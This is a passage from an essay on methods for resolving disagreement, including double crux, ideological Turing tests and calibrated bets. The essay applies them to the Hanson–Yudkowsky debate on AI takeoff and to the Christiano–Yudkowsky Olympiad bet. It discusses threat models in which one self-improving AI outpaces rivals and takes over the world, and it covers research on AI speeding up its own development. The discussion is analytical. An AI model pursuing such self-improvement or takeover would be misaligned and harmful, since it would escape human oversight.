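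Yudkowsky had proposed a rule that might have prevented some of this. Under this rule, people may ask openly whether a simple stated reason is the real one, or whether the belief comes from an intuition or a professional outlook, but they should leave more embarrassing explanations for the other person to consider privately. The rule is sensible for two people who are trying to agree. It is too strict for an onlooker who cannot follow the arguments and has to decide whom to trust, because each side's interests and past accuracy are evidence for that decision.

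The rule is also unnecessary when other people can check the charge. Anyone could compare the two growth models and judge whether Hanson had held them to the same standard, without guessing at his motives.

Hanson handled a similar question well in his 2017 review of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Yudkowsky thought he could infer that his judgement was better than most people's partly from his habits, such as using Bayes's rule and abandoning beliefs in which he had already invested a lot. He also noted that, for any given bias, around 10% of undergraduates do not show it in laboratory tests, and thought that with practice he could do as well as they did. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had offered no evidence that these habits make people reliable enough to justify picking sides among disagreeing experts, rather than attributing his confidence to vanity. The objection still challenged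 Yudkowsky's view of himself, but researchers could test it by comparing the judgements of people with and without these habits.

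## Finding the crux in conversation

Hanson and Yudkowsky could have made progress by finding a crux, even without knowing what had first caused each other's beliefs. To look for a crux, each had to know what the other thought, and they had trouble even with this.

### The debaters' attempts at restatement

Early in the debate, Hanson said it was up to Yudkowsky to show how his abstractions led him to expect a single, suddenly superpowerful AI. Yudkowsky did not respond, so Hanson (2008) wrote the argument out for him in *AI Go Foom*. In this version, a machine can rewrite all its code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. The machine's intelligence should therefore grow faster than a human brain's, and faster still as it gets smarter. Whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. With a large enough advantage,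 one computer could go from less than human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether this was close enough to his argument to be worth answering and, if not, for a closer version.

Yudkowsky described the "format" of his thesis instead of answering yes or no. It was to fit curves to the history of optimization and then apply them to an AI that uses much of its output to improve itself. The result is either flat or explosive, depending on whether the AI is above a certain threshold. He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He apologised twice for having been rushed.

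Yudkowsky's version of the argument differs from Hanson's in at least two ways. It has a threshold below which self-improvement fizzles out, and it rests on evidence from the history of evolution and science. An opponent could answer Hanson's version by pointing to self-improving programs that fizzled out, but Yudkowsky's version predicts such failures, a difference he left Hanson to work out for himself.

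Hanson raised the promising question of which innovations improve the optimizer itself and which improve only its products. Yudkowsky's story seemed to depend on this distinction. Economists already separate changes that raise the growth rate from those that do not, and Hanson said he would watch how the two distinctions compared. Yudkowsky thought the more basic problem was that Hanson wrongly believed he knew what Yudkowsky would say next.

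Hanson's later attempt to describe Yudkowsky's view, as a team of geniuses building a god, went worse. When Yudkowsky rejected the description, Hanson offered to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out. Two days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky listed fourteen positions without defending them, which he wrote went "tremendously against my grain". He reasoned that they could discuss justifications only after they had got his positions straight.

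The list showed that Hanson had misdescribed Yudkowsky's plan. Hanson had written that the AI's makers would probably tell it to love them, their descendants, their associates and their values. In the list, Yudkowsky insists that the makers of a Friendly AI must not give it their personal values, and should have it work out what the whole human species would want on reflection. Hanson replied that this would still impose the makers' own wishes. That may be a fair criticism, but it applies to a different plan from the one he had described.

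The last entry on the list, that intelligence is mostly about architecture and architecture is mostly about deep insights, mattered more for takeoff. In the replies that the ebook reprints, Hanson discussed love and the two-year takeoff but not this entry. He had no easy way to tell that it was more important than the other thirteen, because a list of positions does not show which ones support the rest.

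### Testing a restatement

One way to prevent such mistakes is to let the person who holds a view decide whether the other side has understood it. A reader's comment at EconLog (2011) describes debates at the Long Now Foundation in which each debater stated a position and answered the opponent's questions. The opponent then had to restate the position to the debater's satisfaction. Hanson invited this kind of test when he asked whether his summary was close enough. Yudkowsky answered with a new account instead, so Hanson did not learn which parts he had got right.

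In Bryan Caplan's *ideological Turing test*, outside judges decide whether someone can pass as a believer in the opposing view. Under the rules quoted by Noahpinion (2014), Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. The economist Paul Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. In Bet On It's *The Ideological Turing Test*, Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. Outside judges avoid one weakness of the Long Now rule, under which a stubborn debater can reject every restatement.

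The evidence on how well people can imitate their opponents' views is mixed. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes a 1972 study in which students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War wrote statements they thought typical hawks and doves would endorse. Other hawks then rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks. But *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* found that each party could imitate the other convincingly in 100-word statements. According to Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 746 readers each judged sixteen statements as real or fake and earned up to $4 for accuracy.

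The two studies may have reached different results because they set different tasks. The 1972 students said whether they agreed with a statement, while the later readers guessed whether its author was sincere. A Republican reader can easily believe that another Republican sincerely wrote a crude statement that he would not sign himself. Agreement is the better standard for two people trying to resolve a disagreement, because each has to answer the other's own view, not that of a typical member of the other's party.

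Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, also used the test to measure open-mindedness without relying on self-reports, recruiting 200 people from each side of three British controversies. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people defend their own or the opposite side, in writing or in debate, to try to reduce hostility. Understanding and goodwill help a conversation, but a person can imitate an opponent perfectly and still not know what would change the opponent's mind.

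### How double crux works

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method aimed directly at that question. Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, explains it with an argument about school uniforms. Suppose you think that middle schools should require uniforms and your partner thinks they should not. Call your belief A. The two of you look for another statement, B, that meets three conditions:

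- You believe B, and your partner does not.
- If you learned that B was false, you would give up A.
- If your partner learned that B was true, they would accept A.

B might be the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. If B meets only the second condition or only the third, it is a crux for only one of you. If it meets all three, it is a *double crux*, and you can stop arguing about uniforms and look for evidence about clothes and class.

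Sabien sets out five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case, preferably about what someone should do. Whether Steve should have said hello yesterday is easier to discuss than whether he should be more sociable.
3. Write down your own cruxes separately, then compare lists and look for overlap.
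4. Imagine that B turns out to be true, then that it turns out to be false, and check whether you would really change your mind.
5. Repeat the process with B in place of A, until you reach something you can research or test.

Sabien counts finding B as a success even if nobody can settle it yet, because the two people then agree on what the answer depends on. In the handbook version of *Double Crux*, posted in 2022, he contrasts this with ordinary arguments, where people try to win and so have reason to hide what their beliefs depend on. Someone might bury the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points and let the opponent waste time on the other ten.

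The method relies on people knowing what their own beliefs depend on, and the choice-blindness experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. The fourth step is meant to catch mistakes, but it is only an exercise in imagination. Sabien allows that two people may settle B and find that one of them has not changed their view of A at all. In that case they have at least learned that B was not the crux.

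### Trying it on the takeoff dispute

Hanson and Yudkowsky could have completed the first step easily, since Hanson had already put figures on the gap.

The second step would have taken more work. In June 2008 Hanson had pointed out that their forecasts did not obviously conflict. He was estimating the effect of the next big innovation, whatever it was, while Yudkowsky was estimating the effect of full artificial general intelligence, and neither had said that would come next. By December they were clearly arguing about whether one project would overtake the world, but they had not set a time limit or a measure of power. A concrete version of the claim might be that within two years of the first AI that can do AI research as well as its makers, one project will be more powerful than everyone else combined.

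Sabien's advice to talk about actions would have made the gap look smaller. At the end of the debate, Hanson said he approved of Yudkowsky working on what to do with such power, even if the chance of needing the answer was rather small. He objected only that if enough people overestimated that chance, the scenario would take too much attention from other important ones. By that account, they disagreed about how many people should work on the problem, and someone who put the chance at 1% might well choose a similar number of people to someone who put it at 10%.

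For the third step, the best candidate for B is that a few deep insights would yield most of the gains in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky believed this and Hanson did not. Around the time of the Jane Street debate, both named it as the main issue, which is rare for people who disagree so strongly.

The fourth step shows that B is less decisive than it looks. If Hanson learned that a few insights were enough, he could still expect them to leak to competitors, as he expected other knowledge to. He would then predict a fast takeoff but not a local one. If Yudkowsky learned that progress needed thousands of small improvements, he could still expect one AI to get ahead because it took over many computers or because other AIs could not use what it had learned. Each would probably move some way towards the other, but to agree fully they would also have to agree about copying and about how much of an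 advantage a takeover requires.

They got stuck trying to find evidence about B. On 10 December, in "What Core Argument?", Hanson quoted the question Yudkowsky had exhausted himself over, how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights", and presented another passage by Yudkowsky as the answer. That passage said that evolution threw the human brain together haphazardly, that neurons are slow, and that most possible minds are far more extreme than ours. Hanson objected that none of this settled the question. Yudkowsky replied that the passage was unrelated to the question, which was just what he had been working on that day.

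So Hanson had found the right question but proposed the wrong answer, and Yudkowsky rejected that answer without giving another. The next day Yudkowsky included B in a list of his positions, which deliberately left out his reasons. The fifth step required those reasons, because without them Hanson could not look for something more specific to test.

A reader's comment under the handbook version describes a similar problem. The reader complained that people practicing double crux search their existing beliefs for a testable claim when they should be learning about the subject, like people with no medical training arguing over whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. No textbook available in 2008 would have settled B, but Hanson and Yudkowsky could have gone through the history of AI together and asked how much of each advance came from a single idea.

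Looking for early evidence made sense because evidence about takeoff itself may come too late. According to *Analyzing disagreements*, Hanson thought convincing evidence of foom would appear only once AIs controlled a large part of the economy, and Yudkowsky expected the world to have ended by then. Waiting would therefore never convince Hanson if Yudkowsky is right, and it might take many years to convince Yudkowsky if Hanson is right.

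### Beliefs that rest on many weak reasons

Double crux assumes that a belief depends heavily on one or two others. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that this is rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. He weighs many considerations himself when judging whether God exists or how high the top tax rate should be. If someone persuaded him that the existence of evil was no argument against God, he would probably remain fairly sceptical, and if he persuaded a believer that it was a good argument, she might well keep her faith for other reasons.

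A calculation shows how someone can be very confident without having a crux. Suppose you start at even odds on a claim and find ten independent considerations in its favour, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5:1. Your odds become

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 to 1

or a probability of 98.3%. Now an opponent completely refutes one of the ten. The odds fall to 1.5⁹, or about 38.4 to 1, and you are still 97.5% sure. You can lose five of the ten and remain at 88%. None of them is a crux, although together they account for all of your confidence.

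The factor of eleven between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's odds could have arisen in the same way. If Yudkowsky gave each of ten considerations a likelihood ratio only 1.27 times as high as Hanson did, the differences would multiply to a factor of about eleven (1.27^10 ≈ 11). If Hanson then completely won the argument about one of them, Yudkowsky would go only from 10% to 8%, and both would feel that they had made no progress.

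Lewis also points out that people's cruxes need not match. He and Carl Shulman had bet on a question about the quality of MIRI's research. Lewis expected to think much better of the research if he lost, but he saw no reason for Shulman to think much worse of it if Shulman lost, since Shulman might have other grounds for his opinion.

In the discussion that followed, Lewis proposed a check. If you would give up a belief if you learned that its crux was false, you cannot be more confident in the belief than in the crux. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession, must have other reasons for thinking it would be bad. Lewis was willing to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes people name would fail this check.

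The same reasoning applies to Hanson and the few deep insights. If learning that they existed would have raised his estimate of a local takeoff to 50%, then an overall estimate below 1% means he gave their existence a chance of less than 2%. He never stated a figure, but he would have had to be very confident about the undiscovered principles of intelligence to go that low. If he was less sure than that, he must have had other strong reasons to doubt a local takeoff, such as leaks, and the insights were only part of his case.

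Lewis prefers a method he has seen very good philosophers use. Each person names the considerations that most influence their view, and they start with those on which a change of mind is likely and would matter. They switch topics when progress slows and are content to change each other's confidence a little. Often they stop talking and read about the subject instead. This seems a better plan for a dispute like the one over takeoff, because it works whether or not a double crux exists.

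### Treating a whole model as the crux

CFAR's instructors accepted parts of this criticism. One instructor, who had done much of the work on the method, agreed that people often fail to find a double crux and can make progress with a crux that only one of them holds. He still thought single cruxes were more common than Lewis supposed, especially when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do. In one of his examples, two people were arguing about open borders, and one was surprised to learn that the other expected hardly any more immigration than under existing US policy. They settled that point with published statistics and a rough calculation, which resolved their disagreement.

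Sabien had already allowed for people who have something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough. He advised them to say so and carry on. That is sensible, but it makes the method much more like the one Lewis recommends.

A stronger reply is that the considerations are often not independent. You may have dozens of reasons to think a dropped object accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If you found out you were on the moon, all of them would become irrelevant at once, though none would have been wrong about the Earth. In the example with ten considerations, suppose each counts only if a certain model of the subject is right. Refuting one consideration still leaves you at 97.5%, but refuting the model takes you back to 50%, so the model is the crux.

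Hanson's points about leaks, shared standards and many small innovations all depended on his assumption that AI projects would behave roughly like firms in a growing economy. Yudkowsky assumed throughout that his account of optimization was the right way to describe brains, chips and self-improvement. Correcting one point would therefore have changed little. *Analyzing disagreements* argues more generally that criticizing one piece of a world view often achieves nothing, because the critic lacks the other pieces needed to make sense of it and has to understand the view as a whole.

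The blogger Scott Alexander described much the same divide in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*. He had been on a panel about why people disagree about AI risk. The panel's closest thing to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. Neither group got a fact wrong or committed a fallacy. Alexander used the example to explain why he turns down requests to fund software that maps arguments as premises and conclusions.

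But a whole model is much harder to test than a claim about immigration, and testability was the main reason to look for a crux. If Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that everything depended on whose abstractions to use, they would be back to their November argument about abstractions. Lewis also objected to combining many considerations into one large claim, because countless combinations of small changes could shift a person's view by the same amount, so there is no single combination to discuss.

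### How long it takes and how well it works

People who practise these methods do not expect to resolve deep disagreements quickly. In *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* (2019), Raemon, who helps run the website LessWrong, wrote that two people can spend twenty hours on double crux, trying hard to understand each other, and still each feel that the other is missing the point. He thought it fairly common for a disagreement to take years to resolve when people frame the subject in very different ways. He had seen some major disagreements end within hours or even minutes, but was not sure he had ever seen a complete resolution of one that had lasted years.

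He gave several reasons. Explaining a complicated view might take thirty hours, and people seldom set aside more than four at a time. A listener may understand an explanation at once but believe it only after noticing examples over the next year. A bad first explanation can make someone dismiss better ones, and some people will not change their minds until those around them do. By these standards, five weeks of blog posts was a short conversation. Raemon thought the 2008 debate had not really been resolved, but that the wider argument about takeoff had progressed since, largely because Paul Christiano had reframed it in a way that helped some people stop talking past each other.

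Some readers thought Raemon was excusing bad habits. One argued that people do not resolve disagreements because they have no incentive to. Another wrote that if two people have debated actively for a month without progress, either their method is broken or someone is not trying hard enough. Each complaint could be true of some disagreements and not others, and his examples cannot show which explanation is more common.

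There is almost no controlled evidence that double crux works. The handbook version of *Double Crux* says that the method "has yet to receive formal study". The best figures come from a CFAR staff member's reply to Lewis, which gave ratings from 124 workshop participants who had practised in pairs for about twenty minutes. About half said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 out of 10 on average, against 7.6 for the others. Participants who had easily found an interesting disagreement gave 8.1, against 7.1 for those who had struggled. Ratings were therefore more closely related to how easily participants found a topic than to whether they found a double crux.

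Sabien also described an informal comparison at one workshop. Half the group learned double crux, and the other half discussed how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. But only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions or observations, and this habit, rather than the search for a crux, may explain the difference. Lewis pointed out that the people judging such results had developed the method themselves, and that many participants had paid a lot to attend.

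Researchers have started to design procedures for language models to search for cruxes. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a model to write a short debate between two forecasters who give an event different probabilities, then identify the factual questions behind their disagreement. For each question, the model must give two premises that contradict each other. This requirement alone does not guarantee a crux, because the forecasters can contradict each other on a question whose answer would change neither forecast.

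*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares two kinds of exchange between AI consultants that start with different answers. In one, each must defend its first answer to the end, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky had to at Jane Street. In the other, they work together to find the correct answer, identify a crux at each turn, and may switch sides. Because the questions have correct answers, researchers can check whether the consultants got closer to them. CFAR's ratings recorded only how valuable people found the conversation, and people can give a high rating to a conversation that left them both more wrong.

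## Bets and scored predictions

In a conversation, each side can only judge the other's arguments, but a dated prediction eventually has an outcome that neither side controls. Making one also forces people to name an event and a probability. In 2008, Yudkowsky never stated a probability for takeoff, and the 10% figure for his view was Hanson's guess.

### When an outcome can separate two views

Suppose you give an event an 8% chance and a friend gives it 16%. You agree to pay your friend $333 if it happens, and your friend agrees to pay you $37 if it does not. The bet breaks even at a probability of 10%. Since that lies between your estimates, you both expect to profit, you by about $7 and your friend by about $22.

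The result also gives an onlooker some evidence about whose view of the subject is better. The strength of that evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave to what happened divided by the probability the other side gave it.

| Your estimate | Friend's estimate | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for your friend | 1.1 to 1 for you |
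| 1% | 60% | 60 to 1 for your friend | 2.5 to 1 for you |
| 90% | 90% | No change | No change |

A lot of AI news belongs in the bottom row. If you both think there is a 90% chance that next year's best model will beat this year's, its success won't show which of you understands AI better, however impressive the model is. You may both still feel vindicated, because you both predicted it.

Arguments about takeoff produce many such cases because the two sides differ most about what happens once AI can improve itself without human help. A bet on takeoff itself would also be a poor deal for Yudkowsky, since nobody will be left to pay him if his forecast is right.

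### Looking for a bet on takeoff

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked in an online chat for something to bet on. Christiano also expected AI to bring explosive growth eventually, but only after it had been changing the economy for years. He offered to bet on almost any quantity, partly out of frustration. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who reason as Christiano does, and Christiano thought that anyone who believed this should be able to name a surprise in advance.

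Ajeya Cotra, who took part, used the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk to explain the obstacle. For Yudkowsky, that flight corresponded to the arrival of general AI, which would just happen one day and would be hard to predict from earlier technology. For Christiano, AI had already had its Kitty Hawk moment, perhaps with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and was now in the long process of growing from a shaky prototype into an industry. Both accounts fitted everything that had happened by 2021.

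Yudkowsky expected that if he pointed to a well-measured trend, he and Christiano would both want to bet that it would continue. So he named events that would make him think Christiano was right, such as a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model, or fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect to see many such programmers, and thought that nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until people had already faced the main danger from AI. Yudkowsky had misjudged Christiano's view, much as he and Hanson had misjudged each other's.

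Christiano's own suggestion came closer to the dispute. He said he would be surprised if a clever idea that took little work to find improved results on an established measure more than quadrupling the computing power would. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had exceeded that threshold in 2017. By Christiano's reading of the original paper, it improved translation as much as using about 100 times the computing power would for English to German, and about 10 times for English to French. Unlike Christiano, Yudkowsky expected more gains that large. A bet on this would have tested whether a single insight can put one project far ahead, but they still had to decide which measures were established enough to count.

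They also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a computer would prove it before the world economy was growing steadily at 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought it more likely, but wanted better estimates of economic growth before he would bet even at 80%. World growth was still well below 7% on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) recounts the announcement in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers.

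If Christiano had bet at one in three and Yudkowsky at 80%, the proof would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.4. But Christiano said later in the same discussion that such a proof would not surprise him much, since he expected 7% growth to come fairly late. Whether the proof was "automated" would also have been open to dispute, because a mathematician worked with the model.

### The Olympiad bet

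In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally disagreed about something that would be settled soon, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano had started below 4% and raised his figure after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs.

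Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting for credibility, which Christiano measured in bits, with one bit equal to a likelihood ratio of two. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if none did, because both men expected that outcome.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. The researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold at the contest.

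Even this carefully worded bet left room for argument, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's final wording required an AI built before the contest. Christiano raised the difference in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* and said he hoped they would use the stricter version. The market later resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

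Christiano had also written down in advance what he would conclude if he lost. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, from 30% to about 50%. The odds would rise by factors of 2 and 2.3, respectively. He would also suspect he had been too sure of his picture of the future. But he did not think a gold medal would be much evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving.

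The way the medal was won makes it weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than he had allowed. According to Wei, OpenAI did not use a narrow method built for the task. The model came out of general work on language models, by then the most crowded field in AI, and two companies reached the medal standard at about the same time. This fits Christiano's picture of heavy investment and broad progress fairly well. Yudkowsky's estimate of the timing was better, but the result hardly supports his view that one project will get far ahead of the others.

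The bet also didn't set a distinctive prediction of Yudkowsky's against one of Christiano's. One reader thought that most people in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that specialized software might win gold in a lucky year, and might have solved five of the six problems in 2015. When the result came in, someone else commented that they had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

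One bet of this size could not have settled much. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the odds in his favour would double 16% of the time and shrink by about 9% otherwise, which compounds to an average gain of about 3.5% per bet. It would take about seventy independent bets like this one to multiply the odds by eleven, which is the gap in odds between Hanson's 1% in 2008 and the 10% he attributed to Yudkowsky.

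### Emulations or AI

Hanson and Yudkowsky made no such bets, so later readers have had to extract predictions from their posts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, searches the ebook for claims on which strong evidence had since emerged and asks, for each one, which man's followers would have been more surprised. It concludes that Hanson had probably done a little better, though readers disputed several of the judgments.

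Hanson thought brain emulation was slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. Yudkowsky expected AI first but would not say when, writing "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". By 2026 AI systems were doing a great deal of paid work, while emulation looked about as far off as it had in 2008. Yudkowsky was right about the order, although the retrospective treats this as a small point because both men were so unsure about timing.

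Hanson and Yudkowsky's label "hand-coded" no longer fits AI well. Programmers now write a training procedure, and a neural network learns most of what it knows from human writing. These networks resemble Hanson's emulations in one way, since companies sell their labour for less than a person would charge. So although Hanson's prediction was wrong, much of the economic picture he based on it still applies.

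### Whether learned content passes between systems

Yudkowsky expected that what an AI learned and the improvements it made to itself would not transfer to other AIs, since even AIs of the same design would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to become easy.

Designs did converge. Almost every leading system is a neural network, and most are transformers, so an improvement to the transformer helps with speech, images and text. The retrospective calls Hanson the clear winner on both points. It notes that developers routinely reuse one network's internal representations in another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

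Several readers thought Yudkowsky should have won the point about content. Averaging works only if the networks started from the same weights and shared their early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Developers usually train a new model from scratch instead of reusing what the last one learned, which one reader thought was very surprising on Hanson's view. Another argued that Yudkowsky had meant improvements in how a particular AI thinks, which are stored in its weights, not improvements to the transformer.

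Since then, *distillation* has become a common way around the problem. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the knowledge passes through text and code, and the weights don't have to match. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Reuters cited a US official who said the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

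So Yudkowsky was mostly right about the mechanism, and Hanson about the effect. The effect matters more for takeoff, because a local takeoff requires that rivals cannot catch up by copying. But distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so competitors could not distill a system that a laboratory kept for its own research. The leading laboratories already have stronger models than the ones they sell.

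### Narrow or general systems

Hanson pictured many specialized AIs. Yudkowsky had argued that no machine could easily do biological research as people do "without a whole mind and architecture standing behind it". Yudkowsky was much nearer the truth on this point, because the same family of models writes software and answers medical questions.

Yudkowsky claimed more than this in a 2021 discussion. He said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was, since GPT-3 was simpler in design than he had told Hanson to expect and yet worked across many subjects. He recalled arguing to Hanson that humans have no special brain region for designing cars. The retrospective reports a search of the ebook that found neither that argument nor any clear prediction that simple designs would generalize well.

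In September 2021 Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued" in 2008. He took this as a reason to expect further surprises toward faster progress. That seems fair on generality, where Hanson was further off. But the same systems needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky had thought, and on that point he erred in the direction away from Hanson's view.

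### Architecture, data and computing power

The clearest disagreement about content concerned Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, while Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as "bogus". No leading system depends on Cyc, so Yudkowsky easily won this dispute.

Hanson did better on the broader claim that an AI would need to inherit a great deal from human culture. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credited 18 people for work on data, more than it credited for architecture. Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. Hanson replied that this was very little evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft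 II, which is more like the real world than Go, did start from human games. The retrospective leaves the question open. That seems too cautious if the claim is judged by today's general systems, which all began with human text.

Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a human could run on a 2008 desktop, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". In 2011 Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". This describes AlexNet well, since it used known techniques but ran them on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network.

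Yudkowsky's defenders argued in the comments that ideas had been the bottleneck. One of them wrote that researchers in 2008 would have made fast progress if given the paper that introduced the transformer, but would have needed many years to work out what to do with a shipment of modern chips. Each side can cite figures in its favor. One reader calculated that algorithms became about 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, and that the price of computing fell by a smaller factor. But the computing power used in a large training run grew more than 10,000-fold, mostly because developers spent far more money.

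Yudkowsky has since attributed the heavy spending to researchers' limitations, not to a basic fact about computing. He may be right that a cleverer designer could manage with much less, but a forecast depends on what actual researchers need, and they have needed enormous data centres. This makes it much harder for an unnoticed project in a basement to overtake everyone. It also counts against Hanson's expectation that dozens of groups would compete at the front, because few can afford to.

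The remaining question is whether most progress in AI would come from a few deep insights. Both men had named this as the main question around the time of the Jane Street debate. Yudkowsky said there that "about ten" insights might separate AI from human ability, while Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. The retrospective sides with Hanson, citing Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A reader answered that the transformer was a very simple idea, and that the later models mostly added computing power and engineering. The reader accepted the same history but counted its insights differently. Hanson and Yudkowsky had never said how to count insights, so their best candidate for a crux is also one of their hardest claims to score.

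### One leader or several

Hanson doubted in 2008 that the leading emulation project would be much more than a year ahead. The leading AI companies have stayed closer together than that. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. OpenAI had held the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equals roughly four months of progress. Eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 was released, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied its record.

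The two models may differ in usefulness despite their tie on the index. When Epoch graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, Astra scored 17 points lower. Public scores may also hide a lead, because they leave out models that companies have not released.

The near tie fits Hanson's view better, since he predicts a close race. But it is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because his model also allows a close race until an AI can improve itself substantially. He expected the first AI to reach that point to pull away from the rest, even from a small lead. If each gain in ability speeds up the next strongly enough (an exponent p well above 1), a lead of a few weeks could become decisive.

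### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The takeoff Yudkowsky predicted would happen "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Nothing like that has happened, but AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

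These figures come from the evidence that METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. The redactions bear on the 2008 debate because Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could use its discoveries, as Hanson's view implies, and that secrecy can prevent this, at least for a time.

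The evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence they shared. Outsiders disagreed too. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step, while Anthropic's had doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic might therefore have been benefiting late from the same change in training, and AI assistance might have contributed less than METR thought.

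OpenAI's data point to another kind of speed-up. In November 2026 the company published its record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than over the previous four years, at 0.156 a year compared with 0.022 on the paper's scale.

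gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its March 2026 model combined two years of delayed research. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could also use the computing power it had built up in the meantime. On this account, the steep part of the curve comes from clearing that backlog and will not last. A few more models should show whether it lasts, so this disagreement would make a much better bet than most.

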